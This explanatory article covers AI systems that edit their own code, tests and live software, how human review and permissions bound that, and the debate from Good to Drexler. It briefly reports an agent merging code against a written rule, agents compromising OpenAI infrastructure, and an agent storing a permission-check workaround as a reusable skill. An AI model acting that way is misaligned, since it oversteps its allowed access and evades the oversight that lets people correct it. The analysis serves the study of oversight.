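# AI that edits its own code, tests and running systems, and what this does to capability growth

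## What separates an AI's suggestion from an edit that takes effect

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the process that improves it, so each round can make the next one better or faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of the idea in 1965. Since then, language models have learned to write working code, and much of an AI system is code. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 research papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, and they count several parts of the process as existing engineering practice: models revise their own answers, train on data they generated and rewrite the software that surrounds them.

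Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term more strictly, to mean an AI that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes there that it has not reached that point.

A suggestion is a change that an AI proposes but cannot apply, so a person has to carry it out. An applied edit is a change that the AI writes into files or systems itself, whether or not a person approves it later. Anthropic's records provide some evidence that this difference matters. The amount of code its engineers merged per day stayed flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of offering snippets to paste. The models also improved over those years, so the new access can't explain the whole increase.

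### The parts of the system

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, so it can't open a file. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. It reads input such as a document or an error message, chooses an action such as running a command, looks at the result, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. The scaffolding, often called the harness, is everything around the model that makes this possible, including the prompts, tools, memory and control code. Changing the scaffolding can matter a good deal. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* cites an experiment in which a model's pass rate rose from 40% to 62% with no change to the model itself.

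An evaluator is whatever determines whether a change is an improvement. It can be a test suite (small programs that run the code and compare its results with the right answers), a benchmark, a proof checker, a second AI model acting as judge, or a person. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where "better" has meaning only relative to a specified evaluator.

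Programmers keep a shared version of their code and propose changes to it as pull requests. To merge a change is to accept it into the shared version, which does not yet alter the program customers are using. Deployment is the separate step that puts merged code, or a new model, into live use. The gap between merging and deployment can be short. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, gives an average of 12 minutes there.

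### One bug fix, four arrangements

Suppose a payroll program crashes on a file called "March hours.csv" because it splits file names at spaces. An AI model finds the fault and writes a three-line fix. That fix can reach the payroll run by very different routes.

When a payroll program crashes, a developer can describe the crash in a chat window and get corrected lines from the model. The program stays broken until the developer pastes those lines into the file, runs the program and merges the result. Anthropic describes its own staff working this way with early chatbots.

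An agent with access to the files can make the repair itself, run the tests and open a pull request, which a developer reads before deciding whether to merge it. The edit already exists in a working copy of the code, so the developer only has to judge it. Much current work is done this way, including at Anthropic, where Claude had written more than 80% of newly merged code as of May 2026.

A human approval step is effective only if the agent can't skip it. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes a software project with a written rule that agents never merge changes. On 24 September an agent merged one anyway. Four days later Grazier replaced the rule with a permission on the server, and no agent has merged since. This is only one developer's project, but it shows the difference between telling an agent not to do something and preventing it. GitHub, a code-sharing service, has made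 the same boundary a setting. Each review by its AI reviewer, Copilot, includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready. Administrators can now also let Copilot approve pull requests, but this is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

In a more automated setup, software merges the payroll repair as soon as the tests pass, and a person later audits the results by reading crash reports or sampling merged changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a similar system used at large scale. An AI-written change must satisfy fixed rules about which code it may touch and get a low enough score from a model that predicts production incidents. An AI reviewer must then find no risk signals in the code and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A change that passes all these checks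 merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. For some changes written by people, RADAR allows the merge before human review.

RADAR had merged more than 331,000 human-written and automated changes when Adams and colleagues reported on it. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes. The difference is less impressive than it sounds because RADAR selects low-risk changes, and Adams and colleagues say the comparison is not a causal estimate. The results do show that a big company can run this arrangement at high volume without an obvious disaster.

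Finally, the repair can pass its checks, merge and run in Friday's payroll without anyone reading it before or after it goes live. Intercom approves over 19% of pull requests in its two main codebases with no human reviewer, and RADAR waives even the later review for changes that meet its stricter criteria. People at Meta no longer read each change, but they set the risk thresholds, monitor what they deploy, and can pause the automation when one kind of change causes incidents.

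Chen and colleagues sort arrangements like these by the degree of loop closure, meaning how far the cycle runs without human review. They distinguish three degrees:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person reviews each change. Copy and paste belongs here, and so does the pull request that a developer approves.
- Human-on-the-loop: the signal that a change is good comes from an automatic source such as a test suite, while people audit outcomes and control deployment. This is the payroll repair that merges when its tests pass.
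- Closed loop: the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. The unread payroll repair has this form, although, as explained below, it isn't an improvement to the AI.

The scale records who checks a change, so a suggestion and an applied edit get the same grade if a person reads both. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer version that looks separately at whether the system generates its own tasks, obtains its own feedback, proposes and selects changes, and commits them. An agent could propose every change without committing any of them.

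### What an edit can alter, and for how long

| What the AI alters | Example | How long the alteration lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An output | A redrafted answer, or the repaired payroll program | The product may last for years, but the agent itself carries nothing forward |
| Scaffolding | A new tool, a stored instruction, a different way of retrying failed commands | Across later tasks, until someone or something removes it |
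| Tests | A harder test case, or a deleted one | Until someone restores the old version; meanwhile it affects which other changes get through |
| Training and serving software | A faster routine for training a model or answering users | Until a rollback, though models trained in the meantime keep its effects |
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | An update based on the model's own successful answers | One session for some updates made during use; as long as that version stays in service for ordinary training |

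Deeper edits don't always last longer. Weights are the deepest part of a model that an edit can reach, yet Chen and colleagues describe methods that adjust them for only one session. They also point out that developers can roll back a bad weight update, whereas a corrupted skill (a stored procedure that an agent reuses) can spread through a library that many agents share.

What an edit changes is separate from who applies or approves it, so Chen and colleagues add a second axis to loop closure: what the system improves. This axis has four categories: the system's behaviour in deployment, its learned policy through training, its evaluator, and the process of AI research. Outputs and scaffolding both fall under behaviour in deployment. Chen and colleagues have no separate category for training and serving software, and discuss AI-discovered speed-ups to it under AI research.

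An edit that an AI makes on its own can matter less than one that a human checks and applies. A chatbot that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake is running a small closed loop, since nobody reviews the correction, but the effect ends with the conversation. If an engineer checks a line of code that a model suggested and pastes it into a training program, that line may shape every model the program trains from then on.

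The same approval method can also be applied to the software used to build AI models. PyTorch is a widely used library for building and training them. In its May playbook for AI coding, PyTorch (2026) planned an open-source copy of RADAR, limited to maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the files in question. By November an AI reviewer could approve the maintainers' pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The method is much like the one Meta uses for routine code.

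Other surveys also separate the two questions. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the target of an improvement and the source of its feedback orthogonal dimensions. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses nine dimensions, with separate ones for what is changed, who or what updates it, and the criterion for accepting the change.

### When an edit counts as self-improvement

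The agent that repaired the payroll program may have worked without supervision, and the repair may last for years, but the agent will begin its next job with the same prompts, tools and weights. Liu and colleagues hold that keeping a corrected piece of work does not make the agent better unless the correction also changes something the agent reuses, such as its model parameters or its scaffolding.

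The same fault could be in the agent's own file-reading tool, causing it to fail on every file name with a space in it. If the agent repairs the tool and the scaffolding keeps the repair, every later task runs through a changed system, even though the three lines of code could be identical to the payroll fix. This is self-modification, an applied edit to part of the AI system that makes the edit. The boundary is less clear when the user is an AI company and the "user's program" trains the agent's successor, because a routine bug fix for a customer can then also feed back into the AI.

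A change that is kept is not necessarily an improvement. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of agent skills in which skills written by people raised pass rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models produced no measurable gain. Gong and colleagues describe a more harmful possibility, in which a coding agent gets around a permission check, stores the workaround as a reusable skill, and earns a high task score for it. The agent then applies the workaround again in later work, which does more harm than using it once.

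### Changing the improver and changing the evaluator

Self-improvement is not yet recursive. Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

where $X^{(k)}$ is the thing under modification at version $k$, $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback, and $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. When the agent mends its file reader, $X$ is a tool and $\mathcal{I}$ stays as it was. Recursion starts when the improver is itself one of the things that change. The agent might rewrite the routine it uses to choose which of its failures to study, and then run the next round with the new routine. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives the same test in words: does a retained modification change how the next improvement comes about?

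The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 of computing improving the scaffolding around the language model Kimi K3, which raised its score from 69 to 79 tasks out of 89. The gain persists, so it is self-improvement. But the published result, like many other impressive ones, doesn't show whether the upgraded agent had become any better at finding its next upgrade.

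Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish two kinds of self-improvement by whether the evaluator is fixed. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, leaving no fixed external standard. Suppose a hidden test contains 100 awkward file names and the agent's tool opens 80 of them. After one edit it opens 92, after another it opens all 100, and the loop ends with a clear improvement. If the agent can also edit the test, a rise from 80 to 92 could come from a better tool or from the removal of some difficult names, and the scores alone wouldn't show which.

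There are still decent reasons to change the evaluator. Once the tool opens all 100 files, the test can't distinguish a good tool from a better one. A perfect score also wouldn't reveal that users had switched to another format months ago. Chen and colleagues call this kind of failure "frame lock-in", where an honest and stable loop pursues an objective that is no longer worth pursuing.

Authors disagree about whether recursion requires a changing evaluator. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* holds that a system must make its own tests harder while remaining unable to cheat on them. By that standard, no public system qualifies. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes a recursive case in which an agent revises its own update procedure while the external criteria and the total resource budget stay the same. The second usage fits the question of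 speed better, because a better improver can make later rounds faster even if the test doesn't change. It can also include systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code and measures its performance on coding benchmarks.

Nearly all the papers in Chen and colleagues' survey study bounded self-refinement with a human on the loop, and few describe closed loops of any kind. Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential combination to be a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" without human review. They caution that outsiders can see the leading AI companies' internal work only when the companies publish it, so the scarcity of papers on closed loops is weak evidence about what the companies are doing.

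## The debate over advising AI and self-rewriting AI

People argued about self-improving machines for decades before any program could do much to its own code. Some thought that an AI with access to its own design would differ from every earlier technology. Others thought that an AI could only give advice and still deliver most of the benefit.

### Better designers and seed AI

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a hypothetical machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

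Good's argument holds even if no machine edits itself, because he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones. But it needs a premise that his short version leaves out. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, credits the philosopher David Chalmers with stating the missing premise, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next generation. Without it, a machine that designs slightly better than people might produce a successor only a tiny bit better than itself, and the gains could shrink towards nothing.

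Good also gave the machine an advisory role. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave out this condition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, moved the argument from successors to self-editing. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) proposed "seed AI", an AI built from the start to understand and modify itself, and so to improve recursively. Yudkowsky argues that this would differ in kind from ordinary learning. As people built up science, each discovery made others easier, but the brains making the discoveries stayed much the same. Yudkowsky calls such a process weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains also make the improver more intelligent.

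Yudkowsky said in a 2006 mailing-list message that many of these opinions had changed since 2002, but kept the same basic contrast in a series of posts in 2008. In one example, an AI is given the ordinary-looking programming task of writing a better method for storing and retrieving memories. A person who invents a better filing system still has the same brain, but if the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one and start every later task with better recall, including its next attempt to improve its memory.

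Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that full recursion of this kind had no analogue in any known process. The economist Robin Hanson replied to the 2008 posts that earlier kinds of growth had also opened up new channels for growth, so the question was how closely a self-editing AI resembled those cases. Yudkowsky also guessed that engineers at the chip maker Intel would hardly slow down if they had to use ten-year-old computers. A former Intel engineer disagreed, because chip design depended heavily on simulation and faster computers would shorten the design cycle almost in proportion, though much of the physical experimentation in manufacturing would still take as long as before. Yudkowsky admitted not having known how much the simulations mattered. Engineers were therefore already using Intel's chips to design better ones, so a seed AI's feedback wouldn't be entirely new, though it could be much tighter.

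Yudkowsky didn't expect a weak AI to improve much by editing itself. In his 2002 account, human programmers supply nearly all the progress at first, and their share falls in stages. At one stage, the AI does a significant part of the work, but progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. At the next, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. Claude's large share of Anthropic's merged code is compatible with either stage, because it doesn't show where the ideas came from.

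### When self-editing stops paying

Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software by what the changes achieve. The lowest level, self-modification, alters code without improving it, which is narrower than the term's usual meaning. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves so that a scanner won't recognise them, but do the same damage as before. Self-improvement tunes a program towards a known goal while keeping its basic algorithm, so the easy gains come early and later ones get smaller. Under recursive self-improvement, the system gets better at improving itself, and it might replace its whole algorithm several times.

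Access to its own code isn't enough to keep a program improving. Yampolskiy suggests that if someone applies a program that speeds up other programs to its own code, the first pass might yield a 20% gain and the second 3%, with nothing left after a few more. Each version is better than the last and needs no human approval, but a faster copy mostly finds the same improvements sooner. By similar reasoning, Yampolskiy doesn't count an AI that merely buys more memory as recursively self-improving. It would have to engineer a faster kind of memory.

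In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of the top level. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies the same levels to current systems and places nearly all of them in the middle. It finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached the top.

Yampolskiy also collects arguments that recursive self-improvement is impossible. One starts from the assumption that a program can't solve some problem until it rewrites itself. The argument is then that the rewriting was part of solving the problem, so the original program could solve it, which contradicts the assumption. The contradiction follows only if "can solve" includes building something else that solves the problem. In that sense people can already solve any problem their machines ever will, and the argument doesn't show how quickly that will happen. It also leaves out what the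 program might learn from outside itself between versions.

A more serious obstacle is that a system's complexity might grow faster than its intelligence, making it harder for the system to understand itself. Yampolskiy points out that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. Limited self-understanding would be a severe problem for Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Current systems mostly try a change and keep it if a test score rises, which takes much less self-knowledge but makes their improvement depend on the quality of the test.

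### The proposal to keep AI as a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether an advanced AI needed to act at all. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but the tool summarises its calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these steps in most or all modern software, so they can choose the tool version, which he expected to be extremely useful and far safer. Gwern quotes this proposal at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* before arguing against it.

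For an AI's own code, the difference between a tool and an agent is the difference between suggesting an edit and applying it. Karnofsky's version also requires the AI to describe its calculation honestly and clearly. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* gives a medical example of what can go wrong. A program that only produces text chooses the wording of a patient's report for its predicted effect on the patient. It finds that a sufficiently frightening report will drive the patient to suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. A tool in the intended sense would work out the answer separately from how to present it.

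*Tools want to become agents* raises a different difficulty. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better than anything else the person has, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge or let it improve itself. Honest advice could therefore lead the owner to turn the tool into an agent through a series of sensible decisions. This doesn't show that a tool would turn itself into an agent, because a person would still have to accept the advice.

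### Why Gwern expected agents to win

Gwern gives two reasons to expect tools to lose out. The commercial reason is that waiting for people slows a system down. If a human decision accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system, perfect software can at most double the system's speed. This follows from Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process that nobody speeds up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. As the software improves, the human step takes up a larger share of the total time, so a competitor gains more by removing it.

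Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its actions can choose what to learn from. The Go-playing program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games. Gwern gives many similar cases of programs gaining from choosing which examples to study, how long to work on a problem or how to design a neural network.

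Most of these choices take place inside training. A program can pick its own practice games while a person decides whether to use anything it produces. Gwern's examples are good evidence for giving AI systems choices while they learn, but much weaker evidence for letting them change live software. Gwern's shortest argument is that the best agent can't perform worse than the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and do what the tool does. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to hold back. The argument compares only performance, and a company choosing between the two also has to consider how much harm a wrong action could do.

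The commercial forecast has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that AI companies are trying to make their systems act as agents because customers want it and it makes business sense. Programmers now routinely let agents edit files and run tests. Companies have been slower to stop requiring human approval, and even at Intercom people still review most changes.

### A reviewer who nearly always says yes

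Gwern argues that a person in the loop eventually stops being useful, citing drivers who follow satellite directions without thinking. A stronger example is "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team. People once helped by choosing among the program's suggested moves, but by around 2007, Gwern writes, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing team's human had made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick.

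If the purpose of review is to slow the rate of change, a reviewer who accepts nearly everything still has some effect. An engineer who skims each change for ten minutes and always approves it adds ten minutes to each change. The engineer can weaken this limit by approving larger changes or spending less time on each one.

A reviewer's acceptance rate doesn't show how well the reviewer stops bad changes. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 changes, 10 of which are harmful. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 10 and one who rejects 10 at random both accept 99% of the changes, but the second lets through 9.9 of the harmful ones on average. To tell the two apart, a company would have to plant changes it knows are bad, or trace later failures back to the approvals that allowed them.

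Even a careless reviewer can stop approving changes once something has visibly gone wrong, which is useful but helps only with damage that people notice in time. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital as a case where speed left people little chance to work out the problem before the losses mounted. A reviewer who has stopped reading the code may also have lost the skill to find the fault. Requiring a person's approval therefore guarantees some delay and a chance to halt, but how well the code is checked depends on the person.

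### Drexler's alternative to the single agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, rejected the assumption that rapid improvement has to happen inside one self-rewriting agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a limited task. Developing AI is also a set of tasks, so services can take over more and more of it. One might prepare training data while another writes faster training code and a third tests the resulting models. Better models then improve all three services. The whole process can speed up without any service editing itself or even having a lasting goal.

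Drexler and Gwern disagree about whether narrow tools or agents will succeed commercially. Gwern summarises the report as predicting that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents. In a later post, which *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes, Drexler says he takes the importance of concerns about agents as given, so he didn't treat agents as harmless or impossible. The prediction about narrow tools has fared badly so far, since companies now give general-purpose models a wide range of tools and long tasks. Drexler's account of how AI develops looks more accurate, because improvement at Anthropic and Meta involves many models, test suites and employees, and no single program is rewriting itself from end to end.

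Drexler's case for fast growth depends on services that act, so it does not show that advice alone is enough. A service that trains a model or runs a test is acting, even if its task is narrow and it stops when the task is done. If every service could only print instructions for engineers to carry out, their speed would limit growth, as Gwern's argument about delay implies.

But advice can still lead to large improvements, even if it is applied slowly. Ten suggestions a year that each make AI research 10% more efficient multiply its efficiency by about 2.6, while a hundred automatic edits worth 1% each multiply it by about 2.7. An AI that gave rare but excellent advice could therefore speed up its own development a great deal without editing any code itself. For the growth to compound, each accepted suggestion would also have to help the AI make later suggestions better or sooner. Letting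 the AI apply its own edits removes a delay from this process, but the AI still has to come up with good ideas.

### Whose self is improving?

"Self" is an odd word for what improves if the improvement involves a whole company. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. The article, published in November two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, treats talk of an intelligence explosion partly as a feature of the AI boom. Salvaggio argues that where people draw the boundary around a system affects what they think it can do. Each improvement needs a signal to guide it, and present models can't produce equally good signals for every part of their own architecture.

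In 2015, Yampolskiy noted that a recursive system might replace most of its code from one generation to the next, so that little of it was obviously the same self. He suggested "recursive source-code improvement" as a way around the problem. He also described indirect recursive improvement, in which people and AI programs build better AI together, as they do at AI companies today. Good's argument involves a succession of machines, so it doesn't depend on a continuous self.

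Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses "agency" for something that can be a coordinated group as well as a single mind. The key issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much problem-solving ability an agency gains by using the ability it already has. A company whose models help its staff build better models is reinvesting in this sense. If each round makes the next one faster, progress will accelerate whether people call the improving thing a model, a team or a company.

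This is a good answer to the complaint about the word, but the boundary also matters for other reasons. A company that raises money and buys twice as many chips will probably train a better model. If the company is treated as the self, this could count as self-improvement, although AI may have contributed nothing. The boundary also determines how much a system has to know about itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that a unit can modify itself completely only if it can recover an adequate description of its own structure. A model acting alone would have to do this for its weights and the machinery that runs them, and Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current models can. A company can draw on its code, records and engineers for the description.

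Salvaggio's other objection is about ability, and changing the name doesn't answer it. Companies train models heavily on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and code, but skill at these doesn't imply skill at the rest of research. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents received research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, before the papers had come out. The agents had to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and the human researchers then graded the work. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but they were poor at choosing hypotheses and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

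Salvaggio compares a loop of such agents to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which produces a noise that keeps getting worse. This worry is reasonable for models working alone, but it applies less to a company where researchers choose the hypotheses and abandon the failures. Agents there can speed up the rest of the work even if they can't do those parts themselves.

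## The tools and permissions needed to change running software

An agent can carry out only the steps its owner has given it access to, and can only give advice about the rest. To take the payroll repair from a crash report to Friday's run by itself, it would have to read the code, write files, run programs somewhere safe, run the tests, record its change in version control, merge it, deploy it, and then check data from the live system. The owner can grant or withhold access to each of these steps separately.

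### From reading the code to a tested change

A model that can't see the codebase has to work from whatever the developer pastes into a chat. It can point out that the space in "March hours.csv" probably causes the crash, but it can't check what else depends on the faulty lines. If a separate reporting program gets the word "March" by splitting the same file name at the space, the three-line fix repairs the payroll but breaks the monthly report. An agent with read access can search for every place that uses those lines. It can still miss one, because a large codebase contains more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent has to choose which files to open. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) describes how Google moved code from one machine-learning library to another six times faster with AI help. Rogers and Ranganathan write that coding agents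 do well on small, local tasks, but that migrating a whole codebase takes more than that.

With write access, an AI can apply its edits directly. The developer no longer has to copy them by hand, which is tedious for one file and nearly unworkable for thirty. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of recorded changes by about 40%. Adding agents that edit files alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The effects also followed the release dates of major models, so some of the difference probably comes from better models rather than wider access. A common problem with write access is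 that agents edit more than the task needs, such as tidying an unrelated function while fixing a crash.

An agent that can run code sees the actual error message, instead of having to predict what its fix will do and ask the developer to try it. Companies usually provide a sandbox for this, an isolated environment where mistakes shouldn't reach real customers or data. Google's *Agente de Antigravity*, the documentation for an agent that developers can rent, lists what the agent can do in its Linux sandbox: read, edit and search files, run commands, install packages and run tests.

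A sandbox can mislead an agent if it differs from the real system, because a fix may work in one and fail in the other. A sandbox can also fail to isolate the agent. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service that provided isolated environments for training, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions.

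Tests check parts of the program that the agent didn't consider. If one of them covers the monthly report, it will fail when the agent changes how the program splits file names, and the agent can correct its fix before anyone else sees it. An agent that can't run the tests can only recommend that someone else run them. But if nobody wrote a test for the monthly report, every test passes and the report still breaks. An agent may also run only the few tests closest to its edit and miss a failure elsewhere.

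### From a tested change to a live one

Version control software, most commonly Git, keeps the history of a codebase. Developers bundle related changes into a commit, which they can later reverse, and work on a separate branch until they are ready to open a pull request. An agent with access to version control can present its changes for other people to read line by line. Without it, the agent leaves altered files on one machine, and somebody has to work out what changed. The process tends to go wrong when two people or agents have edited the same lines, or when a pull request is too big for a reviewer to follow. Reversing a commit restores only the code, so if a faulty commit has already caused a payroll program to pay forty people twice, the company still has to get the money back.

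Permission to merge lets an agent change the version of the code that everyone else builds on. Without it, the agent can only recommend a change and wait. Some developers deliberately withhold this permission. *The Agent That Never Merges* (Hutchison, 2026) describes a system at the company Vycari that sorts reported issues, plans the work and builds it overnight, but leaves every merge to a person. A ban on merging fails easily if it exists only as an instruction, as Grazier found when an agent ignored the written rule.

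Deployment requires credentials, the keys or passwords that allow a program to change live servers. Without them, an agent can only report that a new version is ready. But withholding them gives little protection if other software automatically deploys whatever enters the shared code. Google Cloud describes a demonstration in which an AI tool suggested a fix, a presenter approved and committed it, and the commit triggered a redeployment. In such a system, an agent with permission to commit can change the live program without holding the credentials. When an agent does hold credentials, they often grant more access than the job requires. For example, credentials that allow it to replace the payroll program might also allow it to read everyone's salary.

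After deployment, the agent needs data from the live system to tell whether its fix worked. Without this data, it has to wait for a person to report back, and any next step it recommends assumes that the last one succeeded. Access to the data may also let it notice the next fault without being asked to look. In Google Cloud's demonstration, the investigation began with traces, which record each step of a request, and moved through logs to a specific line of code. Monitoring can miss a failure that it doesn't measure. For example, if a payroll program stops crashing but pays everyone for the wrong month's hours, the crash log won't show the error.

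Anthropic gives an example of what access to a live system can add. A routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster of computers running them. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect. Anthropic chose this success story itself, but it does show that the time was spent on testing. A model without access could have listed settings worth checking, but the engineer would have had to test each one.

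### Google's overnight run on its Agent Development Kit

In October 2026 Google engineers published an account of an agent going through most of these steps on a large existing project. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe asking Google's new model to speed up the Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source framework for building agents. ADK has about 205,000 lines of code in nearly 800 source files, plus nearly 17,000 unit tests, each checking one small piece of the code. Speeding up a project this size is difficult because a delay often shows up in a different part of the code from its cause.

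The engineers first gave Argon one paragraph of instructions and no guidance about how the team works. They asked that ADK add no noticeable delay to any agent, that its public interface stay the same, and that every change come with a test that would catch it if it broke later. Argon spent 70 minutes measuring and reading before it edited any of ADK's source code. In about two hours it found real causes of delay, and some of its code from this run ended up in the final version.

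Argon also made mistakes that the project's maintainers would object to. One edit subtly changed a public data format. A new copying routine mishandled some of the imitation events that developers use in tests. It ran only 216 tests, all close to its edits, and left its speed measurements out of the pull request.

For the second run, the engineers put the team's guidelines into the repository and switched on a mode that preserves the goal when the agent condenses its record of earlier work. They also asked for before-and-after numbers in a single pull request and added, "Don't merge it." Argon then worked unattended overnight for 11 hours. Before changing anything, it read 12 guideline files and measured ADK on four workloads, including a 200-step conversation and an app in which 20 sub-agents pass tasks to one another. It was still checking its edits three minutes before it finished. It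 caught a bug in one of them and reran all 16,892 tests.

The second run clearly went better, but it's hard to tell how much the guidelines helped, because the engineers had changed several things at once and Argon worked more than five times as long.

The pull request proposed six optimisations across 32 files, and two of them shipped. ADK used to copy an entire stored conversation whenever it read the history, then pick out the events it needed. One of Argon's edits made it pick out the events first and copy only those, using a faster copying routine. This cut the time ADK spends preparing a long session by about 40%. The other edit stopped ADK from loading software for live audio, video and web servers for simple text agents that don't need it, which made the package load 21% faster from a cold start. Both figures cover only ADK's own overhead. An agent also spends time waiting for its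 model to respond, so its total running time falls by a smaller percentage.

Reviewers rejected the other four proposals even though Argon had run the complete test suite, so passing tests evidently wasn't enough. A maintainer also has to consider whether an edit might break outside programs that depend on the project, and whether the extra speed is worth maintaining more code.

The run was unattended for 11 hours, but people worked on it before and after. They chose the project and the goal, wrote the guidelines, noticed what had gone wrong the first time and decided what to keep. Weale and colleagues were also writing for the launch of the model, which gave them a reason to report a successful run. Their account is good evidence that an agent can produce useful changes to a large codebase overnight, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

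It is also not a clear case of self-modification. ADK is scaffolding for agents, but Argon was running in a different Google product, Antigravity. The agents that benefit are those that other developers build with ADK.

### How far companies have granted these permissions

Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. The amount of code each engineer merged began to rise once Claude could run code, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer. Engineers still direct and review much of this work. Code counted as Claude's may include code for which an engineer chose the task, corrected the agent several times and read every line.

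Google reports that AI writes over 75% of its production code, but that autonomous agents made 7.5% of its pull requests in April 2026 and 11.9% in September. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved.

These numbers don't conflict. Suppose a team merges ten pull requests of equal size in a week. Engineers write two by hand. For another seven, an engineer tells an agent what to build and corrects it when it goes wrong. For the last one, an agent picks a bug from a list and fixes it alone. AI has then written 80% of the week's code, made up of 70% written with human direction and 10% written autonomously.

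A person may still have reviewed that last pull request before it was merged. Google's 11.9% is the share of changes that agents prepared autonomously, while Intercom's figure of over 19% is the share that went through without a human reviewer. A company could have a high figure for one and zero for the other. Both matter much more for loop closure than who wrote the code. Google's autonomous share is small, but it grew by more than half in five months.

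OpenAI found that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total human working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day. The total includes subagents, the helpers that an agent starts by itself. Four agents that work on one bug for two hours add a full agent-workday, even if three of them find nothing.

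The number is easy to misread. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as "more than three days of research output" for each human day, but it measures how long the agents ran, and they could have spent that time badly.

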